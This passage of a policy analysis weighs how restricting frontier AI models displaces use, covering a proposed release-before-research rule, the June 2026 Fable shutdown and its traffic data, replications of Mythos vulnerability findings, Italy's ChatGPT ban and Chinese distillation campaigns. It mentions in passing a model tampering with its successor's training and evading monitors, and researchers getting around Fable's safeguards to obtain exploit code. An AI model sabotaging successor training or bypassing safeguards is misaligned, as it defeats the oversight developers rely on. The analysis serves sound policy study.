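The assumption about the release date is the least realistic. Under Patel's rule, each week Anthropic waited to release Fable would also have delayed its successor by a week, so the company would have had a strong reason to release it sooner. The rule is partly meant to encourage earlier release, but it would also penalise a company for spending another month on safeguards. Patel says companies should take the time to build safeguards, and a regulator would probably have to make sure they did.

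A rule tied to release also needs to define release, or a company could offer its model at a price nobody would pay, or sell a version so restricted that it revealed little about the internal one. And because companies keep retraining their models, the one doing research after 90 days might be considerably stronger than the one the public had been using. The post by annawang addresses this last problem by starting a new wait whenever a version is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait.

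AdamYedidia accepts most of Patel's proposal but is less convinced that a 90-day public trial without incident would be good evidence that a model was safe to build its successor. A trial that revealed problems would be much more informative than one that didn't, because customers use a model for different work than the company does, with less access and fewer chips. A model that behaved well for millions of customers could still behave badly when given access to a company's training code.

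### Misuse

Public release gives a model to criminals and terrorists as well as everyone else. The AI Futures essay concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse over the following weeks or months. It finds the effect of delay unclear over the next few years and probably harmful beyond that, because defenders learn from each release and society copes better with gradual improvements than with sudden jumps. It also judges the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models quite low.

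The answer may differ between dangers. According to the essay, biological attacks probably favour the attacker more than cyberattacks do, but a model can refuse to help with biological weapons without hindering many defenders. Refusing to help with hacking hinders more of them, since people who secure software need much the same help as people who break into it.

The essay also considers a policy of keeping the gap permanently large, so that selected defenders always have better models than attackers. The author thinks this might be the best protection against misuse in the near to medium term. But companies would lose a lot of sales and would have to maintain the policy indefinitely. If it then failed, the public would face several years' progress at once.

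Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. On this view, before a company lets a model do AI research, it has to solve every problem it would have to solve before a release. If the company's monitors can't catch a model helping a stranger make a bioweapon, it can't rely on them to catch the model tampering with its successor's training.

That argument is persuasive when the danger comes from the model, but less so when it comes from the user. A company has few engineers and knows who they are, while a public model has to withstand anyone willing to rephrase a forbidden request many times. A perfectly obedient model could therefore be fairly safe for the engineers to use but very dangerous to sell to the public. Patel's rule would keep that model out of research because of a danger that arises only when the public can use it.

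Anthropic has paused new releases because its misuse filters aren't good enough, so the disagreement now has practical consequences. Under Patel's rule, the models Anthropic is holding back could not do AI research either. People who mainly fear uncontrolled self-improvement would want that restriction. But it would also give a company a reason to weaken its release standards if its rivals didn't face the same rule, which is why Patel wants the rule to apply to the whole industry.

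### Help to rivals

The AI Futures essay says the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that it helps rivals. Other companies can use a released model for their own research or distil it. Either would speed up AI development as a whole and shrink the leader's advantage, which might leave the leader less room to slow down later. The author currently guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback.

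Both the essay and Patel suggest limiting the damage by having public models refuse to do frontier AI research, and the essay notes that Anthropic has started trying this. Such a safeguard would make it harder for a rival to automate its research, but would do little to prevent distillation, because a rival can get useful training data from answers to ordinary programming or mathematics questions. The safeguard could also block some of the outside safety research that is supposed to be a benefit of release, since safety researchers run many of the same experiments as other AI researchers.

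A company can also distil its own unreleased models. On METR's chart, dprkay found that Anthropic's smaller Opus models were improving at nearly 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models, and guessed that Anthropic was partly using Mythos to train Opus. If so, some of an unreleased model's capabilities still reach customers through weaker products, and reach rivals who copy those products.

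### Delay as a first step

A delay that does little good by itself might still make it easier to slow development later. According to the AI Futures essay, this is very possible and depends on the circumstances, but people who favour delay for this reason should admit it, at least to themselves. Rules on release could build up the auditors, tests and legal powers that rules on internal use would need. California's law already combines a report on release with summaries of internal risk. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

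Delaying a model's public release could just as easily become a substitute for slowing development. Once a government blocks public use of a model, the most visible danger is gone, and there is less pressure to address the model's use inside the company. The Anthropic spokesperson who answered Mills rejected this reasoning, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Anthropic's recent conduct gives some support to the hopeful view. The company restricted Mythos in the spring, and in November it announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. But one company's decisions can't show that the restriction led to the delay, and Amodei presents the delay as a response to how fast AI was advancing.

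The November measures are also modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic's pause on new releases has no fixed end, but its own researchers have to wait only two weeks before using a new model, so its current policy is likely to widen the gap between its internal and public models.

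## Users who switch to open-weight and rival models

When a company or government withholds a model, most of the model's users can do their work with another one. They might choose an older model from the same company, a rival's closed model or an open-weight model. Their choice determines who can see how they use it.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that the company providing access to a model is often best placed to catch misuse, because it can see how customers open accounts and pay, whether they use proxies, and patterns in their requests. Anthropic also kept Claude Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. OpenAI can still monitor a user who moves from Fable to GPT-5.5, but no provider can monitor someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies,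 which could keep records but may have less reason to look for misuse.

### Where users usually go

Companies regularly retire old models, which forces the applications that use them to switch models. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined how developers on the code-sharing site GitHub changed their software after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Of 2,236 changes that named a replacement, only 8% moved to a different provider. Between 68% and 74% stayed with the company that had retired the model, and another 16% added a second provider.

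A sudden ban would probably cause more users to switch than the model retirements did. Most of the retirements came with at least 60 days' notice, and the company usually had a newer model to offer. A ban on a company's best model would leave its customers with a worse one.

Kim also found that the median change came 39 days after the old model shut down, so a ban of two or three weeks could end before most projects like these had responded. People who pick a model from a menu each time they start a task can switch much faster.

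### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

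Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including the Americans the order didn't cover. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), so customers had a substitute without leaving the company.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the order could not have removed the ability that prompted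 it, because other American models and a Chinese one already had it.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments.

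### Traffic before and after

The best public data on where users went comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis*, a post on a personal website, used OpenRouter's data to calculate each model developer's weekly share of prompt tokens, the text that users send to a model. The table combines the shares of the four Chinese developers other than Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

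| Share of prompt tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| All traffic (trillions of tokens) | about 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

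At first glance, the order appears to have shifted 3.1 percentage points of share from Anthropic to GLM, and news reports support part of this. Chen and Soni reported for Reuters on 2 July that Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.2, ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter. That ranking is consistent with Anthropic's larger total, because its traffic was spread over several models. But Reuters did not publish weekly shares, and the post has errors, including a date for Fable's return that is two days late.

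The zeros for GLM are also misleading, because the weekly GLM figures match the traffic of GLM-5.2 alone. In the post's own daily figures, an older model, GLM-5.1, processed about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or 1.8% of all traffic. With both models included, Z.ai's share would still have risen a lot, from about 1.3% in the week of the order to about 7.2% in the last week of June.

Anthropic lost share mostly because the market grew. Its volume fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the second week to 5.63 trillion in the fourth, a drop of about 5%. If its volume had not fallen, its share would still have slipped to about 18.6%. The second week is also a poor baseline, since Fable was available for only about half of it. Compared with the first week, before Fable came out, Anthropic's volume was up by about a trillion tokens. Many customers who had tried Fable probably went back to Anthropic's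 older models, as Kim's findings would suggest.

Chinese developers as a group did not gain share either. With GLM included, their combined share was 66.8% in the first week, 67.6% in the second and 65.8% in the last. GLM's gain seems more likely to have come from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent than from Anthropic. These totals don't rule out that some Anthropic users switched to GLM while users of other Chinese models switched to OpenAI, whose share rose by 1.6 points after the order. But OpenAI could still have monitored any customers who switched to its closed models.

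These shares are enough to calculate a weighted displacement quotient, but they cover an unusual group of users. According to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), the figures exclude traffic on developers' own services and do not measure users or spending. They omit Anthropic's direct customers and anyone who runs a model on a private computer, the move that matters most for oversight. OpenRouter users have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than most.

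### A new model, a low price and an old trend

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* says the rollout began on 13 June, while *Quantitative Analysis* dates the announcement to 16 June and the release of the weights to 17 June. The dates may refer to different stages of one launch. A popular new model would have gained users that month even without the order.

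Users can switch models quickly, as earlier launches show. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that use of open-weight models jumped when developers released major new ones, and stayed higher afterwards. Chen and Soni cite an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. No comparable shutdown of an American model preceded that launch.

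GLM-5.1 offers a rough way to separate the two causes because it was available throughout. If the order had driven users to Z.ai, some should have started using GLM-5.1 at once. But from 13 to 15 June, it processed only 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, less than before the order. The first two days were a weekend, but traffic was also low on Monday. It jumped to 231 billion tokens on Tuesday 16 June, the day *Quantitative Analysis* gives for the announcement of GLM-5.2. The timing suggests the launch was the main cause, although some users who lost Fable may have waited for a better model than GLM-5.1.

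Price gave users another reason to switch. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, compares $50 for a million output tokens from Fable 5 with $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Chen and Soni say GLM-5.2 costs roughly a sixth as much as closed American frontier models. The saving on a whole task can be smaller, because GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

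Chinese models were also gaining long before June. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the weekly share of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. By the first week of June 2026, before Fable launched, Chinese developers had two-thirds of the traffic in the table.

Some experts told Chen and Soni that the curbs on Anthropic and the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased demand for GLM-5.2. They may be right about the longer term, because a customer who has seen a government switch off a model overnight has a reason to arrange a second supplier, even after the model comes back. One analyst expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers sending only some of their work to Chinese models. Large companies usually take several months to change systems, so such an effect would hardly show in June.

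In OpenRouter's mid-September rankings, most of the ten models that processed the most tokens were Chinese, and none were Anthropic's. Price could explain much of the list, since five of the ten were "Flash" versions, which developers generally sell as cheaper and faster. A lasting loss of trust in American suppliers is another possible explanation, but it would not explain why the top model was GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from the family that OpenAI had held back in June.

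### Harmless use that moved

Even if the order had caused the whole shift, most of the work that moved was probably harmless. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and roleplay were the most prominent uses on OpenRouter. When a harmless coding project moves from Fable to GLM-5.2, Anthropic can no longer monitor it, but the public loses little protection.

Fable's safeguards make it even less likely that much dangerous work moved to other models. They blocked many requests about hacking, including many harmless ones, so a criminal who wanted help with an attack lost little when Fable went offline and already had a reason to use another model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but its users were selected organisations doing defensive work. The June data shows that some users can move quickly between models, but dangerous work can move with them only if the substitutes can do it.

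### Attempts to match Mythos

*Model Panic*, an essay from the American think tank R Street, argues that restricting Mythos controlled the model but not the capability. Its main evidence is that two security firms, AISLE and Vidoc Security, got comparable results within weeks using older open-weight models, but the firms' own accounts support a narrower claim.

In April 2026 Anthropic published examples of flaws that Mythos Preview found in widely used software. The best known was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which Mythos found and exploited without human help to take complete control of a machine. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, the flawed function and some context. All eight spotted the flaw from a single request, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

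Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are closed, so R Street is mistaken that Vidoc used open-weight models. Vidoc's test was more realistic in one respect, because it pointed each model to a whole file and let the model divide the file into sections to examine.

| | AISLE | Vidoc Security |
|---|---|---|
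| Models | Eight cheap models, most of them open-weight | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both closed |
| Starting point | The flawed function, with context | The file containing the flaw |
| Flaws found | FreeBSD by all eight; a subtler OpenBSD flaw in full by one | FreeBSD and Botan by both; OpenBSD by Opus 4.6 only |
| Not shown | Finding the right code in a large program; a working attack | Full results on FFmpeg and wolfSSL; a working attack |

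Choosing where to look is a large part of finding a flaw. An operating system has a huge number of functions, and AISLE had already picked out the right one for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models also received hints about what to look for. Fort accepts that the experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish, but argues that a well-designed system can narrow down the code automatically and then use cheap models to check it. AISLE runs such a system, so it has both relevant experience and a commercial interest in the conclusion.

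A follow-up test exposed a more serious weakness. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code, AISLE ran six models three times each on the original and corrected versions. The models found the flaw in the original every time, but they also reported a flaw in the corrected version in 12 of 18 runs. Only one model was right in all three of its runs on the corrected version.

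False alarms matter more as the code gets larger. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will produce about 500 false reports along with the ten real ones, and a person or another system will have to sort through them. A skilled attacker could build such a system, but an opportunist who had just lost access to a closed model probably couldn't.

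The replications are weakest on writing a working attack, where Mythos was furthest ahead. The models AISLE tested could discuss how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several suggested plausible approaches once the researchers had described the main obstacle. None came up with Mythos's method, and AISLE didn't test whether the approaches they suggested worked. Vidoc did not attempt this step.

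Independent evaluations place Mythos's advantage in the same area. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

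Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 organisations reported serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262% above their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, which may explain part of the rise. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

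The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore probably did more to limit attacks than to limit the discovery of flaws. Users it shut out could find much of the ability to discover flaws elsewhere, but there was no public evidence that an open-weight model could match its ability to carry out attacks. Later open-weight models have narrowed the gap in discovery. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Code at detecting vulnerabilities. R Street also reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to remove GLM-5.2's safety controls. This suggests interest from the users a restriction is meant to stop, but it does not show how many of them succeeded or had used a closed model before.

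The Japanese company Sakana AI built Fugu, a small model that coordinates other models. According to R Street, Sakana designed Fugu to work around restrictions on access and reported that it matched Mythos and Fable. R Street gives no test results to support this, and *Quantitative Analysis* doubts that Fugu is comparable. Fugu also depends on the models it coordinates. If those are closed, their providers can still see and refuse its requests, although each provider might see only a harmless-looking part of a dangerous task.

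### How far open models lag

Users give up less by switching to open-weight models as those models become more capable. In June 2026 DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. Gordon judged DeepSeek's V4 model to be about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out in February and March. Vidoc used those two models, so an open-weight model might now be able to repeat Vidoc's results, but similar overall ability doesn't guarantee similar results on a particular task.

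On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Stout reports that even sceptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026, which also implies a lag of around half a year. The White House alleges that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable, which would mean that a restricted model was used to create an open-weight substitute for it.

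In mid-2026, the estimated lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on some of the public questions, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. On the general index that OpenRouter displayed in September, Kimi K3 scored 43.8, compared with 49.7 for Fable 5 and 53.4 for its successor, Fable 5.1.

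Mythos's lead in writing attacks should take longer to close. If closed models needed seven months to reach its level on the earlier trend, and open-weight models are another four to ten months behind, an open-weight model would get there 11 to 17 months after April 2026, between March and September 2027. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the seven months runs from 3 to 13, open-weight models may lag by a different amount in hacking than in general, and faster progress would bring the date forward. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has said the company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027.

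A restriction on a closed model can still help during that time, because defenders can fix flaws before attackers can exploit them, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The benefit shrinks if defenders are slow to install the fixes or if the restriction also blocks some defenders. In June the order stopped the Glasswing partners from using Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, while anyone who already had an open-weight model could keep using it.

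## Access bans, foreign users and developers who could relocate

The June order on Fable 5 tried to separate users by nationality and ended in a shutdown for everyone. Most restrictions that follow borders are less drastic, but users can still reach a service from a country that has banned it, and developers can move to a country with lighter rules. There is good evidence that some users get around bans, but not of how many do. The claim that safety rules drive developers abroad rests mostly on warnings.

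### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. Because the ban was sudden and neighbouring countries had no similar ban, economists could treat it as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changed the rules for some people and not others.

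Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for signs that Italians were getting around the ban. They tracked Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and use of Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. To estimate what would have happened without the ban, they used generalized synthetic control. This method finds trends shared by the comparison countries, measures how closely Italy followed each one before the ban, and uses them to project Italy's figures after it. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and projected figures.

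On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52.2 points above the projection, on an index that runs from 0 to 100 and doesn't measure the share of all searches. The effect faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by almost 10%, while use of its ordinary ones barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use itself, and searches show only interest.

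Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half on the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. They concluded that programmers lost time finding a way around the ban and then went back to normal. But only releases, one of four measures of activity, fell significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no fall.

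Kreitmeir and Raschky dropped this account in their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain and expanded the sample to more than 36,000 programmers. They found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days, although Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky left the VPN and Tor figures unchanged but called them tentative. They also noted that many organisations forbid such tools on their devices, which makes VPNs a poor explanation for a quick recovery among programmers who worked for organisations.

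*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found that the ban did reduce output. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Italian productivity, measured by counting new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban (uncertainty range about 2% to 10%) and returned to normal afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users, productivity fell by 15.2%, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found a short-lived gain for less experienced programmers.

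The studies' different lengths can't fully explain this disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found a similar overall fall in the first week alone. They used that result to argue that VPNs had little effect on their estimates, assuming few people would have had one so soon. But VPN searches peaked that week, so the week is a poor choice for a period without VPN users.

The studies also disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues write that Bard didn't launch in Europe until July 2023 and Claude until May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was certainly available. Output fell by 5.2% in projects whose programming languages Copilot supported and by 8.5% in other projects. If some developers switched to Copilot, output would fall less in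 the projects it supported, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

If the 6.4% fall in output is right, the ban stopped some use of ChatGPT, since programmers would have had little reason to slow down if they had all kept using it through VPNs. But the fall doesn't show how much use stopped. Output would fall by 6.4% if the ban stopped all use and ChatGPT had been contributing 6.4% of output, or if it stopped half and ChatGPT had been contributing 12.8%. OpenAI's records might settle this, but none of these studies had access to them. Programmers are also better equipped than most people to get around a ban.

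Italians who used a VPN to get around Italy's privacy ban on ChatGPT were still connecting to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI went on collecting their data, which defeated the ban's purpose, but it could also still refuse dangerous requests and close accounts.

### Anthropic's restrictions on Chinese companies

Anthropic already excluded customers in China when it announced a broader rule in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from restricted countries were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic objected because their home governments can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate.

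Anthropic's new rule excludes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* notes that the rule applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. A rule about ownership should be harder to avoid than one about location, because a company can register a subsidiary abroad fairly easily but can't easily change who owns it.

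Some Chinese developers nevertheless kept using Claude on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's outputs. It reported more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

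The developers got access through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Resellers' customers still use Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic can't easily tell who they are. Anthropic did trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, so resale made monitoring harder but not impossible.

That summer, The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that several Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had unauthorised access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It added that in mid-June Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of another very large distillation campaign. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, also names ByteDance and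 mentions access through overseas entities, which the ownership rule introduced ten months earlier was meant to prevent.

Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing more accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. An updated policy took effect on 12 November 2026, with mixed results so far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that some users lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude.

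### How much use the restrictions stopped

The figures on distillation come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused and has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence and that in some cases industry partners saw the same activity on their own platforms, but outsiders can't check most of this.

Even if all the figures are accurate, they cover only what Anthropic detected. The number of fraudulent accounts it detects can rise because there are more of them or because the company has become better at finding them, just as arrests can rise because of more crime or better policing.

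The figures also don't show how much use the restrictions prevented. If Chinese companies would otherwise have made 160 million exchanges over the same period, instead of 16 million, the restrictions stopped 90% of their use, but if they would have made 20 million, the restrictions stopped only 20%. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how many they would have made without the restrictions, and it doesn't say how many of the exchanges came after the ownership rule.

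The ownership rule may have removed a lot of ordinary business. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the rule could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions. That figure was a forecast, and a company that kept using Claude through a reseller was still paying for it, at least indirectly.

The traffic that Anthropic caught was probably small compared with its normal business. Anthropic doesn't give the length of the exchanges, but if they averaged 10,000 prompt tokens, they would total about 165 billion, or 3% of the prompt tokens that Anthropic's models handled through OpenRouter in the last week of June 2026. If they were five times as long, they would be less than a sixth of that week's total.

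But the volume of use is a poor measure of harm. An ordinary user who gets around the ban writes some code, while a developer can use Claude's outputs to build a model that millions of people might use. Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep its safeguards, although it presents no tests of them. If Anthropic is right, the restrictions could have stopped most Chinese use of Claude and still left most of the danger, because the developers with the strongest motive to get around them kept using it.

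Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines chip controls, because it gives Chinese developers another way to catch up. This would be displacement from one method to another. But Anthropic points out that distillation at this scale also needs advanced chips, so a developer with more chips might distil more. Anthropic would presumably also have blocked an American rival for doing the same. The campaigns are good evidence that Chinese developers broke Anthropic's rules, but weaker evidence that chip controls or country restrictions made them turn to distillation.

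### Warnings that developers will leave

OpenAI has made the claim about relocation most directly, in its warning about "regulatory arbitrage". In April 2025 it also told the British government, in a submission on copyright cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, that companies choose where to train models based partly on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". A developer that trained its models abroad to avoid British copyright law would not be relocating because of a safety rule.

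Other warnings about relocation also have causes other than oversight. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" by a shortage of electricity for data centres. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British organisation for technology companies, 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation stressed a shortage of investment and specialist staff. Britain had no law on frontier AI development for them to escape, and founders who consider moving may never do so.

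Reuters reported in May 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that the company might leave the EU if its regulation proved too strict. OpenAI is an American company, so leaving would have meant withdrawing its products from European customers rather than moving its research. OpenAI has since signed the EU's code of practice.

None of these cases involves a frontier developer that moved its headquarters or its training because of a safety rule. They suggest that developers care about where they can get electricity, chips, money and staff, and that a safety rule would have to be quite burdensome to outweigh all of these.

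### Relocating, withholding a product and renting chips

People who warn of "regulatory flight" often conflate three responses that each avoid a different kind of rule. A developer can move its headquarters, staff or training to another country. It can stay where it is and withhold a product from one market. Or it can keep its headquarters where it is and rent computing power abroad.

| Response | Avoids a rule for developers based in a country? | Avoids a rule for anyone who sells there? |
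|---|---|---|
| Moving headquarters, staff and training | Yes | No, if it still sells there |
| Withholding a product | No | Usually, at the cost of the sales |
| Renting computing power abroad | Only if the rule depends on where training happens | No |

Companies have withheld AI products from users in the EU several times. The clearest case is Italy, where OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT and restored it four weeks later. According to launch dates given by Bonabi and colleagues, Europeans also waited more than three months for Bard and more than a year for Claude, both of which had come out elsewhere a few weeks before the Italian ban. They don't explain the delays. Both delays ended before the AI Act came into force in August 2024, so its duties can't have been the direct cause, although other laws such as the EU's privacy rules may have been.

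None of these delays moved any development. Google and Anthropic could keep building their models as before, and Europeans got them later. A delay may protect people in the EU from a product's faults for a while. But it doesn't stop someone elsewhere from using the product to attack a European company, and Europeans may still be able to reach it through a VPN.

Responses to chip controls are the best evidence that AI developers move activity across borders. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Chinese companies responded to American controls by stockpiling chips, getting computing power through cloud services, and speeding up their own chip development. A developer that rents chips in another country gets much the same computing power without importing them.

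A chip control gives a developer far more reason to go abroad than a safety test does, because the control can make it impossible to train a frontier model at home, while a test adds some cost and delay. The response to chip controls therefore doesn't show that developers would go abroad to avoid tests. Developers who rent chips abroad also remain subject to rules on the finished model. Renting may even add oversight, because the host country and the cloud company can both set conditions on how the chips are used.

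### Why rules on market access are harder to escape

A law can apply to developers based in a country or to anyone who offers a model there. The EU AI Act mostly takes the second approach, so an American company that sells its models in Europe has to comply even if it does all its research in California, and it would still have to comply if it moved that research to Dubai.

Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 a year worldwide, and complying with one country's safety rule would cost it 5 a year. If the rule applies only to developers based in that country, and moving would cost 3 a year, the developer leaves because it would make 97 by leaving and 95 by complying. If the rule applies to everyone who sells there, the developer can avoid it only by giving up those sales. It complies if those sales bring in 20 a year in profit, since withdrawing would leave it with 80, but withdraws if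 they bring in only 3, since it would still make 97.

Market access therefore gives a large market more influence over companies than it gives a small one. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, worry that if Britain imposed requirements that companies didn't already meet, some might leave the British market instead of complying. They think the EU is more likely to influence how companies behave worldwide because its market is larger.

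The size of the fines also affects whether a company stays in the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover, which is more than a year's EU sales for a company that gets only 2% of its turnover there. Such a company might reasonably decide not to sell in the EU at all, while one that gets a fifth of its turnover there has much more reason to stay and comply.

A small country can still use market access as leverage if its rules cost little beyond what companies already do. In the example, a developer that had already paid to meet another country's similar rule might need to spend only 1 more, so it would stay even in a market worth 3. Ritchie and colleagues similarly recommend that Britain align its rules with the EU's requirements for the most powerful models and with the safety commitments that leading developers have already made.

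Rules on market access reach a developer only through its products. A company that sells nothing in the EU, or that keeps its most dangerous model internal, may have little to lose there. A rule that applies where a developer trains its models could cover internal models, but the developer could escape it by moving. A government worried about both internal models and relocation would need both kinds of rule, and similar rules in the countries most attractive to relocating developers would help.

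### Replies to the fear of flight

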